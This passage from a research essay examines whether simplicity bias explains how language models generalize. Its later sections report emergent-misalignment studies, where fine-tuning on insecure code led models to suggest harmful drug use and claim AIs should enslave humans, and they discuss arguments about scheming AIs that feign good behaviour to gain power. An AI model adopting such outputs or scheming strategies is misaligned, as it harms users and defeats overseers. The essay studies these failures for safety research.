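where $D$ is the number of training tokens and $V$ the number of bins. Doubling the data divided the error by about 2.2, and doubling the number of bins multiplied it by 2.5. With 7,000 bins, however, the benefit of more data slowed markedly, and a wider representation hardly helped. This counts against the reply that scale alone would mend the problem.

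They changed the model instead. They gave it coordinates as continuous numbers and added noise to the inputs during training so that small errors would not build up. The model fitted ellipses when it received a long history of positions, but developed internal representations of the force when it received only the most recent ones. Ellipses and gravity both predict the orbits, so the length of the history determined which of two workable rules the model learned. Their test was easier than the original, with a single planet and a star of fixed mass, but it shows that a general preference for simplicity, if transformers have one, does not determine which of two compact rules they learn.

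### Facts that work in only one direction

Language models can fail to apply simple rules, such as that if Anna is Ben's mother, then Ben is Anna's child. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned on statements of the form "A is B" about invented people could not answer questions that started from B. They named this the reversal curse. When asked about real people, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time.

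*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines the test as whether a model that has learned $A\,R\,B$ can answer $B\,R^{-1}A$, where $R^{-1}$ is the proper inverse of the relation $R$. Merely swapping the words in "A is B" can produce nonsense. "Paris is a city" does not imply that a city is Paris, so a model that reversed every sentence would also make mistakes.

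A compact learner that needed both directions would save about half the storage by using a rule to invert the facts. With a million pairs of names, picking out a partner takes about 20 bits, so storing both directions separately takes about 40 million bits, while storing one direction plus the rule takes little more than 20 million. But if the training text contains only one direction, a model's answers in the other direction never affect its loss, as with the prompts that never occur in the experiments of Reizinger and colleagues. Storing only the forward facts then fits the data perfectly without the rule.

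Defenders can count the reversal curse as a success for simplicity only if a program that answers in one direction is meaningfully shorter than one that answers in both, which again depends on the language used to measure length. In most programming languages, a list of pairs is as easy to search by its second item as by its first, so a program that answers both ways is hardly longer. A transformer may store a fact as a link from A to B that it cannot follow backwards, but in that case the curse is explained by how transformers store and retrieve facts.

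*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) supports this kind of explanation. Based on controlled experiments with artificial networks of facts, it attributes the failures to left-to-right training and finds no sign that the models misunderstand inverse relations. Training on both orders made accuracy nearly identical in the two directions. A larger corpus will contain more facts in both orders, so scale can make the failure rarer without removing its cause. Research on the cause continued in 2026, when *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proposed a remedy for ordinary left-to-right models.

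### Choosing the simplest explanation

One can also ask a trained model to explain some observations and see whether it offers the simplest explanation. Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Language Models Do Not Follow Occam's Razor*, built a synthetic benchmark for this. Each problem gives the model an incomplete description of an imaginary world and observations that the description does not explain, and the model has to supply the missing hypotheses. If three animals are all wugs and all shy, for instance, the single hypothesis "All wugs are shy" explains their shyness, whereas a separate statement about each animal takes three hypotheses. The benchmark scores the quality of hypotheses by a measure based on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations.

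The leading models of the time coped with simple worlds but struggled in complex ones and often failed to produce good hypotheses. Worked examples in the prompt did not solve the problem, nor did reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check.

Despite its title, the paper is not direct evidence against simplicity bias in training. The bias concerns which function a network learns, and that function could be simple even if the network writes needlessly long explanations. People often explain things in roundabout ways, and a model that imitates them will too. The result does limit the stronger claim that training for next-token prediction gives models a general preference for simple hypotheses. The small transformers in *In-Context Occam's Razor* picked the simplest sufficient Markov chain, but they had trained on exactly that kind of problem. Larger models would plausibly do better,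 since the tested models did well on the easier problems and those of 2026 are much stronger, but this needs a new test.

### An optimizer with less simplicity bias

The defenders' replies so far all accept that a preference for simplicity is helpful on the whole. Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, argue that language models generalize better with less of it. They start from sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a training method that looks for flat regions of the loss. At each step, SAM first moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It measures the slope there and then applies the resulting correction to the original weights:

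$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, \nabla L\!\left(w + \rho\, \frac{\nabla L(w)}{\lVert \nabla L(w)\rVert}\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. SAM often generalizes better than ordinary gradient descent, and the group wanted to know why.

They analysed a simplified transformer, without the softmax, that learns linear regression from examples in its prompt. It learns one feature at a time, where a feature is a direction in which the inputs vary, and the strongest come first. If a feature has strength $\lambda$ and the model gives it weight $v$, the weight grows early in training as

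$$\tau\frac{dv}{dt} = \lambda^2 v^2 \quad\text{(gradient descent)} \qquad\qquad \tau\frac{dv}{dt} = \lambda^2 v^2 - \frac{2\rho}{\sqrt3}\,\lambda^2 v \quad\text{(SAM)}$$

where $\tau$ is a constant that sets the time scale. The extra term slows down every feature, but it slows the strong ones proportionally more. The slowdown is greatest while $v$ is small, and strong features finish at smaller weights. Gangavarapu and colleagues prove that SAM therefore spreads its learning time more evenly over the features, and they define this as a lower simplicity bias.

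The theorem does not specify how much more evenly SAM learns the features than gradient descent does, and the difference can be small. For example, two features could have strengths 8 and 1, with weights that start at 0.1 and grow to 0.5 and 1 respectively. If $2\rho/\sqrt3$ is 0.05, then by these equations gradient descent takes 72 times as long to learn the weak feature as the strong one, and SAM takes 70 times as long.

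SAM takes too much compute for most language models. When the group tried a variant on Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, it reached a lower loss than AdamW but took about six times as long, and they could not finish the run. They instead imitated SAM's supposed effect by changing the data. They briefly trained a tiny model, Pythia-70M, on 262,000 mathematics problems with solutions and used its losses to separate the problems it learned quickly from those it learned slowly. They then repeated the slow ones, about 38% of the total, when fine-tuning Phi-2, Llama3.2-1B, Gemma3-1B and Qwen3-0.6B.

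Accuracy on mathematics tests rose by up to 18% in relative terms (for example, a rise from 50% to 59%). The gains appeared with both the AdamW and Muon optimizers. Repeating the same number of randomly chosen problems gave about the same accuracy as no repetition, and repeating easy ones made the model worse, so extra training did not cause the gains.

These experiments are good evidence that training on hard problems helps, but weaker evidence about simplicity bias, because the group proved its result only for the simplified transformer and never measured the complexity of what the language models learned. Hard problems may help just because they contain more of what the tests require. The weaker models gained most, which fits the defenders' view that larger models need less of this training.

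The argument also uses "simplicity" in a way that conflicts with other parts of the field. Singular learning theory treats flat solutions as simple, so an optimizer that seeks flat regions should have a stronger simplicity bias than gradient descent. Gangavarapu and colleagues instead measure how evenly training time is divided among features, and by that measure the same optimizer has a weaker simplicity bias.

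## Whether simplicity predicts how trained language models act in new situations

Developers often fine-tune a trained model on a few thousand examples of one task, and people then use it for many others. The examples do not determine what the model does on those other tasks, much as models with equal test loss can behave differently on prompts that never occur in training. A theory of simplicity bias helps here only if it predicts which behaviour the model will adopt. The hardest case so far is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general.

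### Flawed code and harmful advice

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code. Every answer in the training set was code with a security flaw that the answer didn't mention. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new coding requests, but it also gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. For example, it suggested that a bored user look for expired medicines that might make them woozy, and in other answers it wrote that AIs should enslave humans.

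The researchers measured the effect by asking the model eight open-ended questions many times. They had GPT-4o score the answers for harm and left out incoherent ones. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original never did. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, and weaker models showed almost no effect.

Several comparisons narrow down the cause:

- Fine-tuning on similar code without flaws did not produce the effect.
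- Fine-tuning a model to comply with harmful requests made it comply, but did not make it misbehave broadly.
- Fine-tuning on the same flawed code had no such effect when the users in the examples had asked for flawed code, for instance for teaching.
- A base model, which had only been through pre-training, also became misaligned, so the later training that makes a model a polite assistant is not the cause.

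Betley and colleagues infer that the examples' implied intent matters more than the code itself. How far the misbehavior generalizes also depends on the format of the question. In another experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on number sequences that a model had written after being told to be evil, which included many numbers such as 666. The fine-tuned model misbehaved most when the test questions had the same format as the training prompts.

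Other groups disagree about how common the effect is. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports it in three model families and in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, using new sets of harmful advice. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and more often in larger ones. Differences in testing may explain part of the disagreement. According to *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), just lengthening the test prompts substantially changes the measured rate, so rates from different studies are hard to compare.

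### Why the broad lesson might be the simpler one

If the training data contain only coding requests answered with flawed code, "write flawed code" and "behave badly" fit them equally well. Because fine-tuning starts from a pre-trained model, the simpler rule is the one that takes fewer bits to specify as a change to that model. By this measure the broad rule may be simpler, even though the narrow one seems to require learning less. If the model already represents harmful behaviour compactly, strengthening that representation everywhere could take fewer bits than strengthening it only for code, because the narrow change also has to specify where it applies.

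*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared the two solutions and found the general one much easier to reach, as measured by efficiency and stability. Both measures are close to definitions of simplicity from earlier sections. An efficient solution lowers the loss a lot for a small change in the weights, which resembles having a small norm. A stable solution keeps its low loss when the weights move slightly, which is flatness. This is the most direct evidence that a form of simplicity bias favours the general solution, but it doesn't explain why that solution is more efficient and stable.

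Broad misalignment can certainly be compact. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* produced it with a single rank-1 adapter, a small addition to one of the model's weight matrices that leaves all the original weights as they were. The adapter consists of two lists of numbers, $a$ and $b$, and changes the output of the matrix $W$ for an internal signal $x$ to

$$W'x = Wx + (a\cdot x)\,b$$

For a 5,000 by 5,000 weight matrix, the adapter has 10,000 parameters instead of 25 million. It always pushes the signal in the same direction $b$, and $a\cdot x$ determines how strongly. The change is broad if $a\cdot x$ is large for most prompts, and narrow if it is large only for prompts about code. Both versions have the same number of parameters, so the parameter count gives no reason to expect the broad one.

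A better test varies how many domains the bad examples cover. Each additional domain adds a condition to the narrow rule, whereas the rule "behave badly" stays the same length. If models favour simpler rules, broad misbehaviour should therefore be more common when the same number of bad examples covers more domains. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports this result for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. However, the result could also arise because more varied training data resemble more of the test questions.

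Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues looked for a less harmful solution with an equally low loss. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice using different learning-rate schedules (29, according to the conference abstract). Some schedules repeatedly raised the learning rate, which might push the weights out of one solution and into another. None led to clearly better behaviour at a similar or lower loss. In most of their experiments, misalignment increased as the training loss fell. The results show that the broad solution is hard to avoid by changing the schedule alone, but a different training objective might still find a narrow one.

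The timing of broad misalignment is harder to square with simplicity bias. If networks learn simple things first, the broad lesson should come early. But Schreiber and Goldstein found that broad misalignment appeared after the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task, and they conclude that developers can avoid it by stopping training sooner. Betley and colleagues also saw performance on the coding task change before misalignment became detectable at around step 40, but they doubt that stopping early would be enough, because the model was still getting better at the task. One possible explanation is that training first finds a narrow solution and later replaces it with a more efficient broad one, as in grokking. In that case, simplicity would describe the solution training ends with but explain little about how training gets there.

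### The same answers with a different prompt

Simplicity would predict generalization poorly if the same lesson generalized differently for reasons unrelated to its length. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) changed only the prompts in the training data. They put an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every example, fine-tuned models on the usual bad answers, and then tested them without the instruction. Broad misalignment almost disappeared in all three settings, but the models still learned the narrow behaviour.

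The method also works on harmless traits. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. When they included an instruction about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with ordinary capitalization.

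Their explanation is that the instruction makes the training answers less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model in general. The loss function shows why. When a model gives the correct next token a probability $p$, the gradient pushes up that token's score with a strength of

$$1-p$$

If the instruction raises the probability of a Spanish word from 1% to 90%, training's push toward that word falls from 0.99 to 0.10. Most of the remaining push is toward whatever the instruction did not mention, such as the capitals.

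Tan and colleagues found that the meaning of the instruction matters. A prompt that described the flaws in the code worked, but a similar one that mentioned only writing code did not. In another experiment, they taught a model that "Bob" speaks Spanish, and "You are Bob" then worked about as well as the direct instruction. A matching experiment with "Alice", who writes in capitals, showed a much weaker effect, which they could not explain.

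These results are compatible with simplicity bias. If a model already obeys the instruction in the prompt, it needs almost no change to fit the data, so the prompt alters which solution is simplest relative to the starting point. But predicting this effect would require knowing how the model responds to each prompt, and small differences between prompts matter. In the insecure-code experiments, prompts that mentioned malice removed nearly all the broad misalignment, while prompts that mentioned only being evil worked somewhat less well. No measure of simplicity in use would have predicted this difference.

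Tan and colleagues could also bring misaligned answers back with a system prompt that was about writing code and did not mention malice. The models had therefore changed in a way that ordinary test prompts did not reveal.

### Changing what the model read beforehand

Researchers can also vary the pre-training text while keeping the later lesson the same. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. They removed most text about AI from one model's data. To the data for other models, they added artificial documents about badly behaved or well-behaved AI systems, which made up about 1% of the tokens. They then gave the models scenarios in which an AI assistant had to choose between two actions. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

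| Pre-training text | Scenarios that the added documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

All four models had the same architecture and almost the same training, so a general preference for simple functions cannot explain the differences between them. These differences partly remained after identical post-training. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the one trained with documents about aligned AI did so 9% of the time. However, the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI behaved better after post-training than the one trained on ordinary text, so adding text about bad behaviour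 does not always make a model behave worse.

These results describe the models' initial behavior. When Tice and colleagues fine-tuned all four on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice, every model became broadly misaligned, and none was consistently less affected than the others. This is evidence against the idea that good examples in pre-training are enough to stop fine-tuning on one kind of bad advice from causing broader misalignment.

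Later experiments had more success with midtraining, a stage between pre-training and fine-tuning. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), special midtraining text reduced the misalignment rate after the same risky-advice training from 0.41 to 0.17 outside the fine-tuning domain and from 0.49 to 0.21 within it. The rate outside the domain went from 84% of the rate within it to 81%, so the ratio barely changed. By these averages, the models learned less of the misaligned behavior but generalized what they learned almost as broadly.

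*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) separates the two effects in an artificial world where every task has a normal and a misaligned version. For an easy task, the share of misaligned examples in pre-training hardly affected how far misbehaviour from later training spread to other tasks. For a hard task, a larger share raised the spread, relative to misbehaviour on the trained task, from about 0.20 to 0.37. The paper suggests that a model needs earlier exposure to build the representations through which misbehaviour on a hard task can spread.

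The training method can also override the midtraining text. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) gave models different midtraining text, in one case about a charter of principles. After supervised fine-tuning on ambiguous demonstrations, the models behaved very differently. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, they all behaved roughly the same way, slightly preferring profit. When the charter-trained model reasoned in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose against it.

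### Fine-tuning as a choice among characters

A rival account explains many of these results without starting from simplicity. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), published by the AI company Anthropic, proposes that pre-training teaches a language model to imitate many characters, because predicting text requires predicting the people in it. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the assistant. To predict how a training example will generalize, one asks what sort of character would give the example's answer to its prompt.

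Someone who slips security flaws into a stranger's code is more likely than most people to be malicious in other ways, so training on such code makes the assistant more like a malicious character. But a person who writes flawed code on request is just being helpful. This account therefore covers emergent misalignment, the comparison in which users asked for flawed code, and inoculation prompting.

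In its strictest form, which Marks and colleagues consider too strong, fine-tuning works like Bayes' rule. If $P(c)$ is the probability of character $c$ before fine-tuning, then after examples with prompts $x_i$ and answers $y_i$,

$$P(c \mid \text{examples}) \propto P(c)\prod_i P(y_i \mid x_i, c)$$

The table applies this to ten examples, with invented numbers.

| Character | Probability before | Chance of flawed code for an ordinary request | Probability after ten ordinary requests | Probability after ten requests for flawed code |
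|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 99% | 1% | almost 0 | 99% |
| Malicious | 1% | 50% | 99.99% | 1% |
| Honest except when coding | 0.0001% | 50% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |

The last column assumes that all three characters would write flawed code equally often when a user asks for it, so those examples are no evidence of which character wrote them. When the requests are ordinary, the malicious character is 10,000 times as likely as the one who is dishonest only in code. Both characters fit the code equally well, so these odds depend only on how common each character was beforehand, and more training examples would not change them.

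This is mathematically the same as a simplicity prior. In an efficient code, a character with probability $P(c)$ takes $-\log_2 P(c)$ bits to name, which is about 7 bits for the malicious character and 20 for the narrow one. On this reading, the character account provides a language for measuring simplicity, and pre-training determines which descriptions are short in it. Marks and colleagues also connect characters to simplicity, arguing that reusing characters is a simple way for a model to fit its post-training data, and that deep learning probably favours reusing what a network already has over building something new.

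Sterkenburg and colleagues' objection to simplicity applies here too, because someone could always describe the result of fine-tuning as the most natural character. The remedy is again for researchers to measure the characters before they fine-tune the model.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identified a small set of directions in the model's internal activity that were present before fine-tuning and shared by four unrelated domains of bad behaviour. Removing these directions from the activity throughout fine-tuning lowered broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding them to a model that had never been fine-tuned produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. Removing them from the weight updates, rather than from the activity, made no difference, which counts against the idea that the effect is a by-product of the directions in which gradient descent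 moves the weights.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced such features to their likely origin in pre-training text. They studied four open models with sparse autoencoders, tools that split a network's activity into more interpretable parts. Fine-tuning on bad data strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Strengthening individual features by hand made previously well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The group also searched a million documents from a pre-training collection for text that activated the important features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

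Other evidence fits less well. The Bayesian version predicts that a few benign examples should be enough to keep the lesson narrow. If the malicious character gives a good answer to an ordinary question half the time and the narrow one almost always does, each good answer in the training data nearly doubles the odds in favour of the narrow one. About 14 would cancel the 10,000-to-1 advantage. In reality, researchers still disagree about whether mixing in benign data prevents emergent misalignment at all, as *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* reports. Thousands of flawed programs should also have turned GPT-4o into a thoroughly malicious character, but four in five of its answers were not misaligned. (One could reply that villains in fiction are polite most of the time, but then the account predicts less.)

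Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues fine-tuned models on real answers to chemistry questions from an internet forum. Training on the most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, and so did training on the most upvoted ones, to a lesser degree. Good chemistry answers hardly suggest a malicious character, so fine-tuning may instead have partly erased the models' earlier safety training. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) questions whether the character explanations generalize, since they depend heavily on particular training datasets. It instead examines how similar the model's internal representations of different inputs are, and whether the spread of misalignment is surprising given the base model.

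A model's state before fine-tuning helps predict how it will behave afterward. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues used the activity that test questions produced in the original models to predict how harmless the fine-tuned models' answers to those questions would be. Their predictions accounted for 20–50% of the variation, leaving at least half unexplained.

The account may also become less accurate as developers use more reinforcement learning. Marks and colleagues are unsure how completely characters explain an assistant's behaviour, and say that large-scale post-training could create goals that belong to no character. A reader commenting on *the persona selection model* suggests that such training could distort the existing character instead of switching to another.

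### Inferring a system's goals from simplicity

Betley and colleagues stress that the harmful answers in emergent misalignment do not serve any particular goal. A more worrying possibility is a schemer, a system that behaves well in training because it has some other goal and expects good behaviour to bring it more power later. Nobody can rule this out by checking the training loss, since a schemer's loss would be as low as an honest system's. Some researchers have therefore tried to use simplicity to estimate how likely schemers are.

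In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the argument that a bias towards simplicity would favour a schemer over an honest system. An honest system needs a goal that closely matches what its developers reward, and that goal may be complicated. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because nearly all of them give it a reason to do well in training, so training could produce a schemer with a very simple one.

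Carlsmith gives this argument limited weight. It is unclear how strongly training favours such simplicity. A system sophisticated enough to scheme must already represent the goal its developers intend. To adopt that goal, it needs only a pointer to this representation, and pointers to different goals may differ very little in length. A schemer also has to work out repeatedly that good behaviour serves its hidden purpose, and this extra reasoning is a disadvantage. Overall, Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25%, assuming that developers use standard methods to train goal-directed systems capable of it.

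A rough calculation shows how these doubts interact. Suppose we write goals in a fixed code in which no code word is the beginning of another, and the intended goal takes $k$ bits. Suppose the machinery for scheming takes $s$ additional bits, whatever the goal. By Kraft's inequality, the weights $2^{-L(g)}$ of all possible goals $g$ add up to at most 1, so

$$\frac{\text{weight of all schemers}}{\text{weight of the honest system}} \le \frac{2^{-s}}{2^{-k}} = 2^{\,k-s}$$

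If the intended goal is one of about a million concepts the system already has, $k$ is about 20. The odds of a schemer are then at most 1 in 1,000 with $s=30$, but could be as high as 1,000 to 1 with $s=10$. A system that plans ahead for other reasons may already have most of the machinery, which would make $s$ small. Nobody has measured either number, so the simplicity argument is inconclusive.

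### Counting goals, functions and parameter settings

Carlsmith took more seriously a related argument that does not depend on any single goal being simple. The argument is that many more possible goals lead to scheming than to honest good behaviour, so training that selects among systems that perform well seems likely to select a schemer. Carlsmith distinguished a strict version, which treats the number of goals as a guide to probability, from a "hazy" one. The hazy version is only that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone explains why training would avoid it.

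Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning predicts that neural networks never generalize. Of the functions that fit the training data, far more fail on new data than succeed, so a network should almost certainly learn one that fails. Networks do generalize, so counting possibilities must be unreliable.

Belrose and Pope also argued that what we call a system's goals are patterns in its behaviour, which training shapes directly. They rejected the idea that a network has a separate slot for its goal, which training could fill with making paperclips as easily as with honesty. If they are right, the calculation with $k$ and $s$ does not describe anything real.

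Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, answered that the argument about overfitting counts the wrong things and should count parameter settings or programs, because a function is more likely when more of them produce it. Most of them produce simple functions, so networks should generalize, as they do. Counting remains a usable method under this reply, but the argument for scheming becomes much harder to complete. One would have to show that schemers occupy more of the parameter space than honest systems with the same training performance, and the number of possible goals does not show this.

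Such a demonstration is still far off, because experiments on the volume hypothesis needed a great deal of computing to compare volumes even for small image networks. Fine-tuning also starts from pre-trained weights, so if pre-training has made some character easy to reach, the share of all possible parameter settings that produce it hardly matters.

Both sides can also appeal to singular learning theory, which Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues used to argue that a simpler solution can be preferred even if its loss is slightly higher. The theory is a reason to worry about unintended simple solutions, such as a rule of thumb, but scheming also requires a system to recognize that it is in training and to act on long-term plans. It is far from obvious that scheming is the simpler solution.

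### Whether inductive bias is the right level

All of these arguments assume that a bias towards simple functions can be used to predict traits such as honesty. A discussion under Daniel Tan's research agenda, *Understanding and Controlling LLM Generalization*, questions that assumption. Tan asks which behaviours a language model tends to learn when several would achieve a similar loss, and initially equates these tendencies with inductive biases. He proposes to measure them by pairing narrow training sets with broad tests. Emergent misalignment is the standard example of such a pairing. He would then see which changes in training alter the result.

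One commenter objected that research on inductive bias usually concerns "a much lower level of abstraction" than scheming, and asked whether Tan used the term as a metaphor or believed that low-level biases could explain a trait such as "alignment with developer intent". Tan agreed with the concern and said this was why the agenda mostly avoids the term. Tan wants an empirical science of the traits themselves, which would have to be consistent with theories of simpler phenomena but go beyond them. Tan suggests the model's starting state as a likely cause for such a science to study, since a model may learn a behaviour more easily if it already has mechanisms it can reuse.

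The fine-tuning experiments mostly support Tan's choice to work at the level of traits. Researchers changed how broadly models generalized a bad lesson by editing prompts and internal features that they could describe in words, without needing to calculate a description length. But without an underlying theory, each new combination of model, data and training method needs its own experiment. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* illustrates this problem with its contrast between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

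*Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes most accounts of how language models fail on unfamiliar inputs as "post-hoc stories", such as that a model relied on a brittle shortcut. It contrasts them with quantitative theories that could have predicted the failure. The explanations of emergent misalignment were also post-hoc. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that experts surveyed before the discovery became public found the result highly unexpected, and the explanations based on efficient solutions and on characters both came later. The character account has since passed some tests it could have failed. In one, removing features that existed before fine-tuning prevented the misalignment.

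AISI lists several questions whose answers would make prediction possible. It asks for the simplest artificial settings in which a harmful failure is the most probable way for a model to generalize. Researchers could calculate the odds in such a setting before training and compare them with what networks do. AISI also asks whether the learning coefficient, measured during pre-training or fine-tuning, can predict sudden changes in a model's honesty. It calls for a version of the Solomonoff prior that a computer can use, so that guarantees about ideal learners would apply to real ones. Finally, it asks whether researchers can define a measurable sign that a system is concealing a goal, and whether they could forecast the scale at which that sign appears.
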